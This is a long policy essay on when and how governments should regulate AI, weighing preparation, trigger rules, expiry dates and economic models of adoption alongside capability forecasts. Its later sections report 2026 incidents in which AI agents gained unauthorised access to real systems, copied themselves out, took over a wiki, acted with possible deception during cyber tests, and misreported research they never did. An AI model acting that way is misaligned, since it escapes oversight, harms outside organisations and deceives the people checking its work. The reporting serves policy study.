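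Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine public trust and lead to bad decisions. But robust decision-making still needs a model that connects policies to results. The water agency had decades of measurements to build one from. Neither Winter and Bullock nor Narayanan and Kapoor test their proposals in such a model, so their claim that a measure helps in every future is a judgement.

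Analysts can test a policy only against futures they have thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty with frontier AI, because many of its possible harms have never happened and no one has thought of them yet. It proposes that one group regularly write detailed stories of AI disasters while insurance underwriters separately estimate the odds and losses. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, they estimated their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The underwriters' figures for AI would be little better than guesses at first, but the stories could still expose weaknesses that a list of known risks would miss.

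### Incident reporting in three scenarios

A law could require AI developers and major users to report serious failures to an agency within a few days. The agency could then investigate and warn others.

If AI's risks turn out to be mild, few incident reports will describe anything serious. Companies will spend some staff time on paperwork, and officials will get good evidence that stricter rules are unnecessary. Without a reporting law, officials have to rely on sources like the AI Incident Database, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticise because its entries come from news reports and so reflect what journalists happen to cover.

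The law is probably most useful in a middle scenario. If an AI system at one wastewater plant malfunctions and releases untreated effluent, the agency can tell every other plant with the same system to switch to manual control, which may spare other towns the same harm.

In an extreme scenario, reports might reveal a near miss while there is still time to respond. For example, a company might report that an agent had copied itself to an outside server, months before a more capable agent could do so without being noticed. But reporting does not help if the first serious failure is irreversible, if the AI hides what it has done, or if nobody has the authority to act on the report.

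Companies sometimes disclose failures voluntarily. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2026. Mackenzie Arnold, who leads LawAI's work on US policy, considered voluntary reports insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate, and a government response planned in advance. OpenAI apparently knew for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki, which is a good argument for a reporting deadline.

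### How a trigger rule works

A trigger rule, also called an if-then commitment, is a rule that legislators adopt now but that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Its appeal is that people who disagree about AI's future can agree on what to do if a particular thing happens.

LawAI gives an example from *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper by two researchers who usually disagree about how much to regulate. They imagine a law against exporting AI models with certain dangerous abilities. The law would take effect only once AI had made it cheap to obey.

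- **Condition:** an automated system exists that can tell whether a given model falls under the law, and every affected company can get it on fair terms.
- **Measurement:** the system wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models, misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and costs no more than $10,000 per check. It also produces a summary that a person can review.
- **Consequence:** the export restrictions take effect one month later.
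- **Official:** the US Secretary of Commerce decides whether the condition has been met.

The two researchers present this as a trade in which supporters of regulation agree to wait and opponents commit now to accepting the rule later. A fixed starting date would be a poor substitute because AI might advance faster or slower than expected. They also think the trigger would bring the rule into force at roughly the right time, since AI that can check compliance so cheaply is probably advanced enough to need regulating.

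This last claim is doubtful. The trigger depends on the cost of obeying the law, which may fall long before or long after models become dangerous. The companies best placed to build the checking system are also the ones the law would restrict, so they have a reason to charge $11,000 for it or not build it at all. A government could avoid this by paying for the system itself.

The error rates would be hard to verify too. To be 95% confident that a system misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would need to test it on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss. They are unlikely to have that many. Even a system that met the standard could raise many false alarms. If companies used it to check 10,000 models, of which 10 were dangerous, it could flag about 100 harmless ones.

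The researchers admit a simpler flaw in their draft, which is that nothing in it forces the Secretary of Commerce to decide. A Secretary who opposed regulation could keep the law from taking effect indefinitely. Legislators could set a deadline, let a court order a decision, or have the law take effect automatically unless the Secretary found that the condition had not been met. The last option is the strongest, but it may also put a bad rule into effect by default.

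Other trigger rules depend directly on how dangerous a model is. Karnofsky has proposed that developers commit to shutting down a model if it shows a specified dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. This kind of trigger is closer to what the public cares about, but the list of abilities has to be complete. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that anyone can describe even the weapons example precisely enough in advance, let alone harms that nobody has imagined. Triggers are therefore useful alongside officials' judgement, but relying on them alone would be risky.

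### Powers that officials could abuse

Better-prepared governments may use their powers too readily. In a later article on radical optionality, Bullock (2026) concedes that critics may see the approach as giving the government new powers and trusting it not to invent reasons to use them. He cannot promise that officials would never abuse those powers.

The US government's actions in June 2026 suggest that the danger is real. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, but Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details. The Pentagon had been in a bitter dispute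 with Anthropic since the company sought limits on how its models could be used. The legal basis was also uncertain, because a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server may not be receiving an export.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that officials used a blunt export power because they had no trusted process for checking the claim and no milder remedy. He proposes a dedicated review agency with its own emergency powers and protections against political or industry control, which is the opposite of what someone who fears heavy-handed government might conclude. The June order is good evidence that a lack of preparation does not restrain a government, but it does not show that the same officials would have used a better process fairly.

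Winter and Bullock share this worry, so they left wider emergency powers out of *Radical Optionality*. Most of their measures would be hard to use against an opponent, since good testing staff can't close a company. But the omission weakens their plan in an extreme scenario, where a government might need to stop a model within hours. They rely on Congress and the White House to supervise the agencies, which is little protection if the White House is behind the abuse. A commenter on Bullock's article pointed to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026, after which the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An American AI agency may now find it harder to stay independent, so its powers need to be narrow and open to quick court review.

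More staff may not improve agencies' decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) warns that if agencies' incentives stay the same, greater capacity may only produce better-looking justifications. He is writing about agencies that use AI, but the point applies equally to agencies that hire AI experts.

### When preparation replaces action

Preparation, like a modest AI law, can let legislators feel they have dealt with the problem even if no company has to change anything. *Against AI Half Measures*, by two American law professors, similarly argues that lawmakers who go straight to weak guardrails never ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. Calling a measure "no regret" can hide this problem, since a family that never regrets buying a smoke alarm may still bitterly regret buying no other fire protection.

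Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, preparation is valuable because officials will have a plan ready when politicians want one. But in that case governments will act only after something has gone badly wrong, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

The fourth assumption of radical optionality is also a problem for its own programme. If institutions take years to build and dangerous AI arrives in one year, governments that start building now will still be unprepared. They would need some binding rules in the meantime, even crude ones.

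### Preparation and middle rules compared

In practice the two approaches overlap a great deal. Supporters of both want incident reports, whistleblower protections, outside testing and more experts in government. Bullock also considers radical optionality compatible with strict liability for some harms and with duties that let companies choose how to reduce their risks. A government that adopted all of this would already have something close to middle rules.

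The two approaches differ mainly in what officials can do when a test goes badly. Under Amodei's proposal of June 2026, they could block the model. Under radical optionality, they would learn about the danger but might need the legislature to give them the power to block the model, unless a trigger rule had already done so. Rules built for intermediate risk also impose burdens immediately, even in a mild scenario where they turn out to be unnecessary.

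The earlier invented example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a government prepares but imposes no binding limits until it sees evidence of danger. It loses 1 unit in the mild scenario. If it notices the danger and acts in time, it loses 15 in the middle scenario and 65 in the extreme one. If it doesn't, those losses rise to 40 and 100, the same as under light rules. At the original odds of 40% mild, 50% middle and 10% extreme, preparation has a lower expected loss than middle rules only if the government acts in time in at least 93% of cases. If the odds are 80%, 18% and 2%, acting in time in about half of cases is enough.

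## Whether it costs more to regulate too early or too late

A government may act too late if it prepares but imposes no limits, or burden a technology that turns out to be harmless if it legislates now. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how likely serious harm has to be before regulating too early is the less harmful mistake to risk.

### A cut-off for acting early

Suppose AI will cause serious harm with probability p, and otherwise needs no new rule. If legislators pass a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, society loses C before they repeal it. If they wait and the harm is real, society loses H before they pass a rule. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C from acting now and p × H from waiting, so waiting is better when p is below C / (C + H).

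Say an unnecessary rule costs 5 units a year for four years, so C is 20. The harm costs 20 units a year for three years, because officials take one year to detect it and legislators take two to respond, so H is 60. The cut-off is then 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. A government that puts the chance of serious harm at 15% should wait, and one that puts it at 40% should act.

As in breakeven analysis, legislators don't need an exact figure if every plausible value supports the same decision. If estimates range from 30% to 80%, all of them favour acting, but a range of 5% to 50% leaves the question open.

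How long each mistake lasts matters as much as its annual cost. If the unnecessary rule survives for 40 years, about as long as California's furniture flammability standard, C rises to 200 and the cut-off to 77%. If the harm is permanent and society bears it for 30 years, H rises to 600 and the cut-off drops to about 3%. People who agree about the odds can therefore disagree about when to regulate because they expect different mistakes to last.

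The calculation also assumes that the rule prevents all the harm from the day it takes effect. It leaves out the cost of complying with a rule that proves necessary. If compliance cost 5 units a year for three years, the benefit of acting early would fall from 60 units to 45, and the cut-off would rise to about 31%.

### Expiry dates and faster legislation

An expiry date lowers the cost of regulating too early. If an unnecessary rule lapses after two years instead of four, C falls to 10 and the cut-off to about 14%, so the government that put the chance of harm at 15% should now act. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous may therefore have good reason to support a temporary rule while opposing a permanent one.

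This assumes that legislators renew the rule if the harm is real. If they let it lapse and take a year to restore it, the loss from acting early grows by 20 units in the harmful case, and the cut-off rises from 14% to 20%. Renewal is hard to predict. The US Congress let a ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004, but it repeatedly renewed surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 that also had expiry dates. An expiry date forces legislators to decide again, but they may not know more by then. A rule that lasts only two years may also be weaker, since a company can postpone a risky project until the rule expires instead of making the project safer.

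Preparation reduces the harm from acting too late. If a government has staff and draft laws ready, so that legislating takes one year instead of two, H falls to 40 and the cut-off rises to about 33%. A government that puts the chance of harm at 30% can then wait, though without the preparation it should act.

In this example, preparation is most valuable to a government that is undecided. At a 25% chance of harm, preparation reduces the expected cost of the best choice from 15 units to 10. At 40% it does not reduce that cost, because the government should act immediately anyway. A government can also combine an expiry date with faster legislation. The cut-off is then 20%, close to the original, but regulating too early and regulating too late both cost less.

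### Harm that cannot be undone

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a technology that people may be unable to give up, so the harm may continue after a rule arrives, unlike in the first example. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, discovered at an unpredictable time. Some of the sectors using it would then be unable to switch back and would keep suffering the damage.

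Society learns about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology is safe. In one numerical example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, that chance has fallen to about 8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology first and the others should follow as confidence grows. In their example, a disaster leaves half the sectors that use the technology unable to stop using it and does damage worth one to five times those sectors' output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

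In this model, faster technological growth can justify slower adoption. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology leaves the trapped sectors worse off. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. When the damage is smaller than the technology's own output, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

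The estimate of almost 60 years depends heavily on how much people value the future. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future output by 4% a year, and their model works only if the technology grows more slowly than that. Growth of 3.8% is very close to that limit, so lasting damage gets about seven times as much weight as it does at 2.6%. The case for caution about irreversible steps is much stronger than the case for any particular timetable.

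Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could correct this. The ideal tax would rise as the technology became more powerful and fall as people became more confident in it. It would eventually fall to zero only if people learned about the risks faster than the technology improved. If officials can't set a separate tax for each sector, they could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, chosen by when they expect to know enough. By the same reasoning, a date fixed in advance may come too soon if AI improves faster than people learn about its risks.

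### Learning from use

Waiting reveals much less about a harm that appears only once people use the technology. Gans (2024) models this over two periods in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In the model, wider use in the first period makes any harm more likely to be discovered before the second.

Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4 in each period it is used. A government thinks there is a 35% chance that the system is harmful, so it expects to lose 0.4 in the first period by allowing it. But full use will certainly reveal any harm, and the government can then withdraw a harmful system or keep a safe one. The second period is therefore worth 0.65 on average, or about 0.59 if the government values it at 90% of the first. The total is positive, so the government should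 allow the system despite the expected loss at first. If use revealed nothing, the government should allow the system only if the chance of harm was below 25%. Learning raises that limit to about 39%.

The answer changes if people cannot stop using what they have adopted. With the same numbers, a government that puts the chance of harm at 20% would allow full use if there were nothing to learn, but irreversibility makes it more careful, and it should start with about 69% of full use. A government that puts the chance at 27% would allow no use if there were nothing to learn, but should still start with a partial trial at about 45%.

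Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover a product's harms without releasing it. This works well for products that behave much the same in a laboratory as in the world, as many drugs do, but less well for learning how people will respond. A chatbot that writes essays may discourage students from working, or it may tutor them patiently, and a test before release is unlikely to show which effect is larger.

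A limited release can reveal some of these effects while exposing fewer people to them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) recommends a limited release when the risk is uncertain. The regulator would cap the number of test users, then use the results to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. Britain's financial regulator has let firms test new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have adopted the approach.

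Developers would choose tests that are too large. Suppose a test on 10% of the population is certain to reveal any harm, while a test on 2.5% has a 50% chance of revealing it. A regulator who counts the harm to everyone might choose 2.5%. The developer might choose 10% because it bears little of the harm and is more optimistic about the system.

Making developers pay for damage afterwards doesn't solve this problem, because an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. An upfront tax could work if the regulator knew what each developer believed, but developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they were. This is a good argument against relying only on compensation, as Howell's approach largely does.

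Guerreiro and colleagues assume that officials can reverse the initial release, which is realistic for a chatbot on a company's own servers but not for an open model. They also assume that a smaller test does less damage, which may not hold for agents that can escape during development, as OpenAI's did.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | How people learn about harm | Can they stop using the technology? | Effect of learning on early use |
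|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | By waiting | Not always | Slows it |
| Gans, reversible case | Through use | Yes | Speeds it up |
| Gans, irreversible case | Through use | No | Slows it for optimists; may speed it up for pessimists |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Through limited use | Yes | Allows a small trial first |

Most of the disagreement comes from assumptions about whether people can reverse adoption and whether they must use the technology to learn about it. The authors might well agree about any particular product. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that experiments in a few sectors could be worthwhile if early use teaches people how to use a technology safely.

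Different kinds of AI fit different models. A hospital can usually stop using a program that sorts patients, and may discover the program's faults only by using it, so a trial makes sense. The case for thorough testing before release is much stronger for an open AI model. The most capable agents are harder to classify, because researchers must build them to learn how they behave but need not release them.

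*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning and assumes that nobody can reverse an expansion of the technology. In its model, the company gains more than society if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad. The paper recommends that the regulator cap how far the company may expand the technology in each period and raise the cap as the evidence allows.

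They prove that this cap gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows. A company that stays below the cap does so because bad news might still arrive, and its caution benefits society too. The regulator would also have no reason to abandon the cap later. But the guarantee covers only uncertainty about the company. The regulator still needs to estimate how likely the technology is to be dangerous, which is what people disagree about most.

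A cap that follows the evidence has an advantage over a rule with a fixed expiry date, which may lapse before anyone has learned anything. But the proof doesn't show how high the cap should be for AI. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models looked premature. They reasoned that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught researchers a great deal. Shortly afterwards, AI companies disclosed that summer's failures.

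### Spending before the danger is certain

A government can also pay for research and defences without restricting anyone. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending would be worthwhile. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%.

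Jones's main example has a 1% chance of human extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, even if people care nothing about future generations.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $300 billion for the US, was best in 65% of them, and spending nothing was best in 33%. An amount in between was best in only about 2%.

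Whether any spending is worthwhile depends on the product of three numbers: the value of removing the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP; the share of that risk that one year's GDP would remove; and the number of years available. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar costs more than it achieves. In the main example, the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 3. It falls to 0.3 if the chance of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, and to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective. Spending nothing is therefore best when the risk is very low, when money does little to reduce it, or some combination of the two.

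The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, such as an extinction risk from 0% to 2%, and nobody has measured how well the money would work. It is therefore not the probability that large spending would be wise. The government in this model also learns nothing over time, so it has no reason to wait. Jones does find that a closer danger justifies faster spending, with 16.9% of GDP a year if the risk is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty.

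Unlike this kind of spending, restrictions might delay AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only people already alive, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

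Lost cures increase C, the annual loss from an unnecessary rule. If C is 50 units instead of 5, the cut-off rises from 25% to 77%. But if a catastrophe would also deprive future generations of their lives, H is far greater than for existing people alone. Bostrom leaves those generations out and acknowledges that other factors matter too. His argument is therefore a strong reason to count the losses from delay, though only a weak one for thinking they settle the question.

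### Rules that only partly work

If a rule prevents only half the harm, acting early saves 30 units instead of 60, and the probability of harm above which acting early is better rises from 25% to 40%. If the rule prevents none of it, waiting is better however likely the harm is.

Early rules are probably worse designed than later ones, because legislators know less when they write them. Suppose AI causes 20 units of harm a year without regulation. An early rule would prevent half of that harm, while a rule passed three years later would prevent all of it. If the early rule delays the better one by another three years, society suffers 10 units of harm a year for six years, or 60 in total. Waiting would also have led to 60, from three years at 20 units. In this case, acting early has no advantage at any level of risk. This may be the best argument for expiry dates, since a bad rule that lapses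 on time can't delay a better one for long.

An expiry date can't prevent all the harm from a bad rule, because companies may abandon research for fear of a future rule, and an expiry date in the eventual law won't bring that research back. Gans cites a study of medical implants by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting fell by 35% after a potential expansion of product liability.

Rules that slow AI development work only if researchers use the extra time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can keep the monthly risk of catastrophe to around 1% while delaying AI by no more than a year. Many of its numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the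 company devoted all its computing power to safety, so the work would take about 17 months in total.

Development at full speed takes 18 months in this scenario, so a year's delay allows 30 months in total. No rule can therefore let the regulator keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes.

One plan is to do the safety research first, then develop AI at the original pace. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late would need only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to match the original pace of capabilities research. It could use much of the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which Gan's version of this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

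These results make early limits look attractive if safety research is productive, but nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk of catastrophe. A government could learn more by funding the research before imposing a long delay, if the danger is not already close.

### Rivals and lobbyists

Most of these models assume that a single government is in charge, and Gan represents foreign competition only as a deadline. If foreign developers would cause half the harm whatever one country did, the cut-off is again 40%.

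Competitors may also restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, both slow down without government intervention because they have too much to lose. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety and more patient companies both favour restraint. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the US and China.

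Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that hides its latest model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), both companies may continue until disaster if each takes too long to discover that the other has stopped, even though each would have stopped if it had expected the other to. Very low trust has the same result. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

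Competition therefore weakens the case for early limits in one country but strengthens the case for early disclosure. Requiring companies to disclose what they have built inside their laboratories could make it easier for all of them to show restraint.

None of these models includes lobbying, although Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant companies may shape regulation to serve themselves. Lobbying can make either mistake worse. If companies delay a necessary rule by a year, H rises to 80 and the original cut-off falls from 25% to 20%. If companies that profit from an unnecessary rule keep it in force for another year, C rises to 25 and the cut-off rises to about 29%. Lobbyists can also influence the estimate of p, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about how dangerous their systems are.

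## How fast capabilities grow, and whether governments would notice in time

All these calculations depend on rough estimates of how likely serious harm is and how soon it would come. A legislator who writes rules for the middle scenario also needs to know how long it would last. It is fairly easy to describe the harm in that scenario, such as a broken water plant that engineers can repair, but much harder to say which AI abilities would cause it or when.

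### Forecasts of different milestones

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, reports forecasts made between 20 April and 11 May by a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

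Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s. The forecasts are also for when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it arrives.

Anthropic's surveys seem to point to a much earlier date. In August 2026 it asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

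The two sets of results are compatible. An AI system could make a great discovery in chemistry while remaining worse than a good accountant at accounting, or too expensive to replace one. The 91% is a share of people, not a probability, so an employee who thinks the discovery slightly more likely than not may count the same as one who is certain. Anthropic's staff know more than most people about unreleased models, but they also chose to work for a company that expects rapid progress and have a financial interest in its success.

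None of these questions is about harm, though the Forecasting Research Institute came closer when it asked how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. AI could be that important in a mild, middle or extreme scenario.

Forecasts of AGI also change quickly. In 2025, several forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later, and in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier again. A law tied to a particular date could look premature one year and late the next.

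### Measured progress

Measurements of AI capabilities are more reliable than forecasts, and most show fast improvement. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The later model used tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

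METR measures progress by timing human experts on software tasks of different lengths, then working out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the predicted increase had already happened.

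In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on the same model's hacking ability in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. A regulator who had planned by the trend would have had about seven months less than expected to prepare.

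*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, an ability that matters for recursive self-improvement. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every model, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the tasks under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. A model that needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 would be twice as efficient. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

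The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final results have not started improving faster. Measured against the experts' results, their quality has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can hold because progress usually slows late in a project, so a slightly better final result can take many more hours of computing to reach. The gain in efficiency may matter more to a company short of chips, while the final result is more informative for a government that wants to know what AI can achieve at its best.

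### Open-ended research

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that a computer could score quickly. Much research can't be scored that way, and AI does far worse at it. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect institutions to slow AI's effects more than limits on its capabilities will, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these two kinds of work. Their CRUX project tests AI on long, messy tasks.

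*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's main test so far. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a further allowance for chips. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission, giving one agent 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

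The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but their judgement was poor. They tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. Within ten hours they had dropped their most ambitious aims, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures probably did not come from one model or its software. The result may not hold for the stronger models that companies have released since.

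Other tests support it, however. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for another human researcher. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

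AI agents have weaknesses beyond judgement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. Agents can also misreport their work. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 papers on scientific problems from researchers at US national laboratories. None of the papers met all the researchers' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

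These results are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon conduct research without people, but they are much less reassuring about cyberattacks. AI improves fastest at tasks with immediate feedback, and an agent that tries to break into a computer finds out at once whether it has succeeded. AI could therefore cause serious but recoverable harm well before it can do original science.

Evidence from inside an AI company gives some support to the argument that institutions slow AI's effects. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. This shortage of attention limits how much useful work a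 company gets from its agents. It also leaves much of the agents' output unread, which makes harmful behaviour harder to notice.

### How long the middle scenario would last

TasteVal shows how hard it is to tie a middle scenario to a level of ability. For the same models on the same tasks, efficiency at choosing experiments doubled every three months, while the quality of final results doubled every 14.6 months. If both trends continued for the three years a law might take to draft and phase in, efficiency would grow about 4,000-fold and quality between five and six times. Neither trend is certain to continue.

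Forecasts can be very sensitive to such measurements. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a substitution they call naive, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. People also disagree about what research ability implies for everyone else. METR (2025) surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about the causes of this disagreement.

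A government that took a year to notice the middle scenario and two more to legislate would have rules in place for the last seven years of a ten-year scenario, but a two-year scenario would end a year before the rules took effect. Governments probably have time to react if the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates are right. If the faster forecast is right, only rules that legislators adopt beforehand would help, and they would have to become stricter without a new law.

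A middle scenario is specific enough to plan for as a type of harm, such as an attack on a hospital's computers or a failure at a water plant, but nobody can yet define it by a period of years or a range of test scores.

### AI agents on real systems

The closest thing governments have had to a warning is a series of incidents in 2026, when AI agents several times acted on real systems outside their tests. In the most serious one, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face.

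One incident happened at a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In late July it was testing how well agents could hack, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Cyber Daily reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of it, in nine of its 43 runs. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the behaviour included possible deception and was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

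Anthropic found four cases in its records in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as severe.

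In October Anthropic disclosed some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had exploited a basic software flaw, got around restrictions on data and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and informed the White House and the agencies.

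The public learned of some of these events much sooner than others. AISI began investigating within an hour of noticing the behaviour on 28 July and published its findings on 4 August. The January case at Anthropic became public on 9 September, about eight months after it happened. If TasteVal's recent trend held throughout that delay, leading models became about six times as efficient at choosing experiments over the same period. The German wiki case at OpenAI also took many months to become public.

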